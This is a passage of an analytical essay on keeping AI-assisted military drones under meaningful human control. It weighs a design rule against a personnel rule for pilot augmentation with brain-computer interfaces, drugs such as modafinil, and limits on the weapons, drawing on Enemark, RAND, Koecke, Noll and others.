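If a weapon must stay under human control, it may seem to follow that the human must stay unaugmented. But there are two separate rules here:

- **The design rule:** an unaugmented person must be able to control the weapon.
- **The personnel rule:** nobody may augment the person who controls it.

An air force can accept the design rule and reject the personnel rule. It could make its drones wait the six seconds that an ordinary pilot needs to stop an attack, and also let pilots wear a BCI if they want one. The device would give a pilot a little time to spare. If it failed, the pilot could still stop an attack on an airliner, just as the driver of most cars can still steer, with more effort, when the power steering fails.

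If the air force dropped the design rule, it could build drones that wait only as long as an augmented pilot needs. Pilots who cannot or will not use the device would then be unable to supervise those drones. If the air force kept the personnel rule, nobody could supervise them.

The design rule needs a sensible baseline. An unaugmented pilot can still be rested and well trained, wear glasses, and have a good display and a manageable number of drones. To test a drone against the rule, an air force could switch off every BCI and run exercises that include false targets. It would have to decide beforehand how many false targets the pilots must reject.

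### For and against brain-computer interfaces

Enemark accepts both rules for BCIs. He concludes that drones should remain "meaningfully controllable without this kind of human augmentation" and that air forces should avoid using BCIs to supervise them. He grants that a BCI might spare some civilians by making overrides faster. But he thinks two risks outweigh this benefit: captors might harm pilots who could still be directing a drone, and pilots might stop distinguishing the AI's judgement from their own.

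Both risks depend on the device. A removable cap that only reads a deliberate "stop" command avoids the first and most of the second. Enemark also makes his conclusion conditional, calling this kind of warfare unjust if BCIs turn out to have these effects. He therefore gives a good reason to keep two-way implants out of cockpits, but a much weaker reason to ban caps.

Enemark does not estimate how many civilians a faster override would save, so his claim that the risks outweigh the benefit is a judgement. The laboratory results make that judgement easier to defend, since a BCI saves a fraction of a second by replacing a hand movement, and even a modest risk to the pilot could outweigh that benefit.

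Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) are more favourable to BCIs in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They suggest that BCIs may become the only way for people to stay effectively engaged in wartime decisions. Enemark quotes this prediction, which applies only if AI makes battles move faster than people can decide. Some American scholars call this possibility "hyperwar", and some Chinese scholars call it a "battlefield singularity". Binnendijk and colleagues do not claim that it will happen, and they doubt that a BCI would be enough if it did, because a decision made that quickly might leave no room for reasonable moral judgement.

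In July 2018, technical and military experts played a table-top game designed to find out whether brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) would be useful. They worked through two urban battles, one to clear a building and the other an ambush with a casualty to evacuate, and could use seven imagined BCI capabilities. They found the most uses for those that helped people and machines make decisions together, controlled machines directly, or improved physical performance. The game shows what experts would want from working BCIs, but it is not evidence that such devices can be built.

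The players also worried that soldiers who relied on BCIs might become unable to fight without them. An enemy could jam the devices, which depend on detecting very weak electrical signals. The players therefore wanted soldiers to keep their radios and keep practising traditional navigation. This precaution is close to the design rule, so people who favour BCIs can have their own reasons for accepting the rule.

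Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, argue that neurotechnology could improve soldiers' thinking and help armed forces use AI in autonomous weapons. In a passage Enemark quotes, they say that networks joining brains and machines can bridge the responsibility gap by keeping an operator in the loop to apply "legal and ethical judgment". They add that armed forces would need collaborative command and a framework of "cyborg ethics" to secure human control and responsibility.

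This argument works only if the operator applies judgement. It is therefore least convincing for the devices that would save the most time, because they act before the pilot has worked out what is wrong.

### Augmentation with conditions

A middle position, drawn from several writers, permits augmentation if it is reversible and voluntary and leaves the operator a conscious veto. On the veto, Koecke finds it lawful to fire through a BCI by a deliberate mental command, but unlawful to let the weapon fire on a reaction the soldier has not noticed. On reversibility, Binnendijk and colleagues think that devices worn outside the skull may be easier to undo and control than implants. They also suggest a way outside the chain of command to object to harmful uses, similar to the US State Department's "dissent channel". *Neuroenhancements in the military*, a study of staff officers' attitudes, discusses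 the Hybrid Framework, a set of rules that includes transparency and maintaining the soldier's dignity.

A veto over each shot is not enough if the device also affects how the pilot judges the target. The "cognitive autocorrect" that Kamienski fears could suppress a pilot's doubts without the pilot noticing. The pilot would still have a veto but would no longer see a reason to use it. The middle position must therefore also require that the device not change the pilot's view of a target without the pilot noticing.

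Gielas describes two ways to turn restrictions like these into law. States could ban especially risky types of BCI, such as invasive ones, or ban the use of BCIs to control weapons directly. She prefers narrow bans because a general one could delay treatments for patients. She cites as precedent the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited lasers designed to blind people but not other military lasers.

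Neither ban matches the middle position very well. A ban on invasive devices would still allow a worn cap that fires a gun on a reaction the wearer has not noticed. A ban on controlling weapons through a BCI would prohibit that cap, but it might also prohibit one that can only stop an attack. A ban on firing through a BCI without a conscious decision would be more precise, but it would be hard to verify. The difference may lie entirely in the software, so inspectors could not tell from examining the cap whether it waited for a deliberate command.

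### What the theories of control rule out

The main theories of meaningful human control set conditions on decisions, weapons and the people who are accountable for them, but none requires the operator's brain to be unaugmented. The table applies these theories to a pilot who uses a BCI.

| Account | Does it rule out augmentation in itself? | When would a BCI undermine control? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | When it starts an attack although nobody has acted, or the pilot acts without knowing why the system proposed the target |
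| Roff and Moyes | No | When the pilot cannot predict or understand what it does |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | When the decision is not conscious, or nobody has tested the pilot and device together |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | When it makes the system respond less well to moral reasons, or nobody who understands it can be held responsible |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | When it stops the pilot from catching malfunctions, fairly answering for the result, or deciding as a moral agent |
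| Kwik | No | When the person deploying the drones cannot foresee how the pilot and device will behave |
| Dignity argument | No | When the machine in effect decides that somebody should die |

On some of these accounts, augmentation could increase control. Suppose a pilot with a BCI stops more attacks on airliners without also stopping more attacks on real bombers. The pilot and drones together then respond better to the reasons that matter, which is what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking. But a device that secretly calmed the pilot would fail an older condition they build on, that the process leading to a decision must be the person's own. Such a device would have something in common with brainwashing, whereas a pilot who knowingly drinks coffee has taken responsibility for the effect.

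The argument that comes closest to ruling out neural links in themselves is Gregor Noll's, in *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014). It has four steps:

1. IHL presupposes that the thinking behind an act of war takes place in one human being and depends on language.
2. Weapons that draw on neuroscience spread this thinking across people and machines, and largely remove the role of language.
3. This unsettles the distinction between superior and subordinate, and with it the basis of responsibility under IHL.
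4. Nobody can therefore assess whether future uses of these weapons would be lawful.

The first step is doubtful. In an ordinary air strike, analysts, lawyers, commanders, software and a pilot already share the thinking, and the law deals with this by giving different people different duties. Noll could answer that screens and spoken orders leave some record of who contributed what, while a direct link to the brain may not. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of neural interfaces, raises a similar worry. The law now distinguishes human operators from technical systems and holds the operators responsible, but an interface that enhanced the operator's thinking would make the two hard to separate. This is a good objection, but better records might reduce the problem. The objection also doesn't apply to modafinil or glasses, since the thinking still takes place in one head.

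Noll accepts that operators might be able to apply IHL if somebody thoroughly reviewed their decisions, but he thinks the review would cancel the time gained. The illustrative time budget supports this for firing. A device that acts on the brain's first response saves 4.8 seconds by skipping diagnosis, decision and the hand movement, and a review that restored diagnosis and decision would take 4.5 of those seconds. His point is weaker for a device that only stops attacks, because the drone can pause immediately while the pilot thinks.

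### Coffee, glasses and implants

Some people doubt that anyone can draw a principled line around augmentation. Nobody thinks that pilots lose control of their weapons by wearing glasses or drinking coffee. Coffee and training both affect the brain. Modafinil does much the same for a tired pilot as coffee, so objecting to only one of them seems arbitrary.

At least one official body has treated caffeine and modafinil as alternatives. In 2009 the health authority of Queensland, Australia, suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, note that the authority preferred caffeine to drugs such as modafinil only because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get. They add that people tend to view medical enhancers more negatively than "natural"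 ones, and that some of this stigma may be irrational.

Still, two things can be very different even when the boundary between them is vague. No exact amount of alcohol makes a safe driver dangerous, but legal limits for drivers are useful. It is harder to work out which differences between augmentations matter.

| Augmentation | Can the pilot undo it? | Does it supply a judgement about the target? | Can it act before the pilot decides? |
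|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | At once | No | No |
| Coffee or modafinil | Within hours | No | No |
| Training | Hardly at all | No, but it shapes the pilot's judgement | No |
| Cap that reads deliberate commands | At once | No | Only by mistake |
| Cap that reads unnoticed reactions | At once | No | Yes |
| Implant that delivers an AI's conclusions | Possibly only by surgery | Yes | Depends on the design |

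Reversibility can't be the only criterion, because pilots can't simply unlearn their training. Invasiveness is also a poor guide to control. An implant that sends only a deliberate "stop" leaves more of the decision with the pilot than a cap that reacts before the pilot does, although the implant carries far greater medical risks. The pilot's control depends mainly on the factors in the table's last two columns, so it would be sensible to draw the line between different kinds of BCI rather than between all BCIs and coffee.

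Another possible test is whether the pilot can feel the effect, as people usually can when coffee makes them more alert. Modafinil does not clearly pass, because the sleep-deprived Belgian student pilots who took it were poor judges of their own performance. Still, the drug does not provide a judgment about whether an aircraft is a bomber.

In *Who Should Enhance?*, Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent (2014) focus on the purpose of an activity rather than the means people use. They argue that cognitive enhancement is wrong in some activities, including some kinds of education, partly because it would undermine their purpose. A student who is supposed to learn by working through a problem gains little from something that removes the need to do so.

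For weapons, this approach makes the answer depend on why the pilot is there. If the pilot is there only to protect passengers, any safe device that catches more errors without stopping many more well-founded attacks serves that purpose. If the pilot is also there to judge whether somebody should die, a device that makes that judgement for the pilot defeats the purpose, even if it saves more passengers.

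### Could a pilot have a duty to be augmented?

The personnel rule would be hard to keep if the law came to require augmentation. The BMJ blog post *Nootropic Drugs in the Professions* (2012) shows how the argument for such a law might begin. People whose work puts lives at risk have a responsibility not to impair their minds, for example with alcohol. The post asks whether they might then also have a responsibility to keep their minds as sharp as possible, and so to take drugs that sharpen them.

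The duty to be as sharp as possible is much more demanding than the duty to be unimpaired, which a sober, rested pilot has already met. Nobody can ever finish becoming as sharp as possible, because there could always be another pill or a newer implant.

Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent give a more careful argument, though they discuss only drugs and civilian professions. First, new knowledge has created duties before. Once doctors knew that cleaning their hands with carbolic acid prevented infections, and the acid was cheap, safe and widely available, they had a duty to do so. Second, society already expects some people, such as drivers with epilepsy, to take medicine that affects the brain for the sake of others. Third, worries about safety need not rule out every drug, since doctors have long prescribed the stimulant methylphenidate to children.

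They conclude that professionals could in future have a duty to take an enhancer in emergencies, but only if the drug was effective and reasonably safe and no less invasive option, such as a nap or a replacement colleague, was available. They accept that the drugs of 2014 did not meet this standard. They also cite the legal scholars Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen, who found that surgeons in England and Wales had no legal duty to take enhancers, largely because of doubts about effectiveness and side effects.

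The comparison with drivers is imperfect in two ways. A driver who does not want the medicine can stop driving, but a military pilot cannot always decline to fly. The medicine also only brings the driver up to an ordinary standard, as modafinil does for a tired pilot. An implant for a rested pilot would go beyond that standard. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent think the second difference matters little, because the duty exists to protect other people. They may be right about the duty's purpose, but the ordinary standard still usefully limits how much anyone can demand.

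The law of war could extend this argument. An air force that already has a faster override would find it hard to justify leaving it unused, and by the same reasoning an available augmentation could count as a feasible precaution and therefore a duty. This is convincing if the device works and willing pilots have trained with it, but much less so if the pilot refuses, because the pilot's brain is not military equipment. The air force can also take other feasible precautions, such as finding a willing pilot, sending fewer drones or choosing another weapon. The state should therefore have a duty to arrange the attack differently rather than require the pilot to accept the device.

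Few augmentations would currently pass Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent's test. An implant fails as long as a better display would help more, since a display is not invasive. Modafinil might pass if an exhausted pilot had to protect a busy air route and nobody could take over, though coffee would probably work as well for the first few hours.

Another question is whether augmentation gives pilots heavier duties. Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber, in *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, separate this from the question of whether professionals must enhance themselves. A project described in University of Oxford's *Research Questions* examines both questions for military personnel, including whether refusing to enhance oneself could be negligent and whether enhancement raises the standard of care.

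In a hypothetical case, two pilots each have 5.8 seconds to stop an attack on an airliner, and both fail. The unaugmented pilot needed six seconds, so nobody could fairly blame them for being late. The augmented pilot needed only 5.7 seconds and could have succeeded. It seems fair to expect more of the augmented pilot, provided investigators first check that the device was working. But pilots who knew this would have a reason not to volunteer for the device, because it would expose them to more blame.

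A duty to use augmentation would also weaken the condition that augmentation must be voluntary. The design rule protects the pilot as well as civilians. If an unaugmented pilot can control the drones adequately, a commander cannot easily claim that somebody must accept an implant to keep airliners safe.

### Faster pilots, faster machines

Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that a faster exchange of information between people and AI might speed up decisions even more, leaving less time for human thought and giving algorithms more influence. A device meant to preserve human control could therefore reduce it.

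Suppose the drones wait six seconds before firing because a pilot needs that long to stop them. A brain-computer interface then cuts the pilot's time to 5.7 seconds. If the air force keeps the six-second wait, the pilot has 0.3 seconds to spare. If it shortens the wait to 5.7 seconds, the augmented pilot has gained nothing, and an unaugmented colleague who takes over will always be too late.

The air force could also use the gain to give each pilot more drones. If each drone can fly unattended for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the simple formula for supervising several machines gives a limit of 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5 drones per pilot. If a BCI cut the 10 seconds to 8, the limit would rise to 40 ÷ 8 + 1 = 6. Supervising six drones would take up all of each 48-second cycle, so the pilot would still have no time to think.

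Nobody has observed this with BCIs, because no armed force is known to use them to supervise real weapons. But it is a reasonable prediction. The players in the RAND game expected BCIs to let one operator control several machines at once, which armed forces want.

Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a possible "enhancement race", in which governments that fear falling behind adopt riskier devices with fewer legal and ethical safeguards. A ban on augmentation would remove one cause of acceleration but not the others, since weapons are already getting faster without augmented operators.

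Koecke rejects the idea that armed forces have no choice but to keep up. She gives two replies to a commander who says that the speed of modern combat makes it necessary to fire through a reactive BCI. First, if the law prohibits the device, it does so for both sides, so neither is at a relative disadvantage. Second, armed forces help to set the pace of combat through the weapons they choose, so a force that has sped up the fighting with reactive BCIs cannot then use that speed to justify them.

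Her second reply also applies to drones. An air force that programs its drones to fire after four seconds cannot excuse itself by saying that its pilots had only four seconds. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department study centre, similarly argues that any accountability gap involving AI comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology.

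Both of Koecke's replies have limits. The first depends on the enemy obeying the law, and even an enemy that does could use fast software. The second is convincing when an air force chooses the time and place of its attack, but much less so in defence, because a ship's crew cannot choose the speed of an incoming missile.

### Limiting the weapon instead

Instead of making pilots faster, a military could restrict the weapon. Enemark cites a proposal by Gillespie, another writer on autonomous weapons, to preserve human control through "built-in limitations" on AI. For example, designers could limit how fast the software processes data, so that it does not overwhelm the person supervising it. An air force could also give each pilot fewer drones, or confine the drones to places where they are unlikely to meet an airliner.

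Giving each pilot fewer drones can let the pilot check every target when a slight gain in speed would not. In the earlier example, five drones picked targets at the same moment, and the pilot had time to check only two. A BCI that saved 0.3 seconds per target would not give the pilot time to check a third. With only two drones, the pilot could check both targets.

An air force with ten drones would then need five pilots to supervise them instead of two. This is a serious drawback because air forces want loyal wingmen partly to put enough aircraft in the air with fewer pilots.

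Enemark also objects to slowing the machines, because deliberately holding back an AI could conflict with the need to act faster than an enemy. He finds problems with all three options he considers, which are giving up human control, slowing the machines and augmenting the pilots. Yet his final recommendation, that people must be able to control the drones without BCIs, seems to require slower or more restricted machines. That may well be the best of the three options, but he does not estimate how large a military disadvantage it would bring.

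The disadvantage depends on the kind of fight. If two jets fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 3.6 kilometres in six seconds. That might matter little to a pilot attacking from 50 kilometres away, but it could be fatal at five. A slower side may lose civilians as well as aircraft if its drones wait too long and enemy bombers get through to a city.

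An air force can therefore vary the limits. Near a busy air route, the drones could wait six seconds and propose one target at a time. Over an empty stretch of sea, they could act faster, and a ship's gun could fire at incoming missiles without waiting. These exceptions would reduce the military disadvantage while keeping most of the protection for passengers. They would not help where airliners and enemy aircraft share crowded airspace, which is also where a mistake is most likely.

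The objection that a slower side may lose is also a weak argument for most BCIs. Suppose an enemy drone with no human supervisor decides in half a second, while an ordinary pilot takes six seconds. A BCI that replaces the pilot's hand movement would reduce the pilot's lag behind the drone from 5.5 seconds to 5.2. If a lag of 5.5 seconds would lose the battle, one of 5.2 seconds probably would too.

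A reactive BCI that can only pause attacks is a stronger alternative to slowing the machines down. In the illustrative time budget, it could pause a drone's attack 1.2 seconds after a visible sign of error. The air force could make its drones wait only 1.2 seconds, plus another six whenever the device detected a reaction in the pilot's brain. Suppose the device detects 91% of the machine's errors and raises false alarms on 9% of sound attacks. In 1,000 engagements with 20 errors, it would pause about 106 attacks. The average wait would be 1.2 + 0.106 × 6 ≈ 1.8 seconds, less than a third of the six seconds an ordinary pilot needs.

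This is probably the best case for augmentation, but it depends on a detector that nobody has tested with weapons and on a display that shows something surprising. It would also break the design rule, because an ordinary pilot could do almost nothing in 1.2 seconds. Engineers could partly fix this by making the drones return to a six-second wait whenever the device is switched off or stops working. A pilot who refused the device could then still control the drones, but would be slower and might be pressured to accept it. A device that seemed to be working but had stopped detecting the pilot's reactions would be more dangerous, because the drones would still wait only 1.2 seconds before firing.

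Even if the device worked perfectly, about 894 of the 1,000 attacks would go ahead before the pilot had consciously decided anything. Somebody who wants human control only to prevent mistakes might accept that, but anyone who thinks that a person should decide on each attack would have to accept the slower drones instead.
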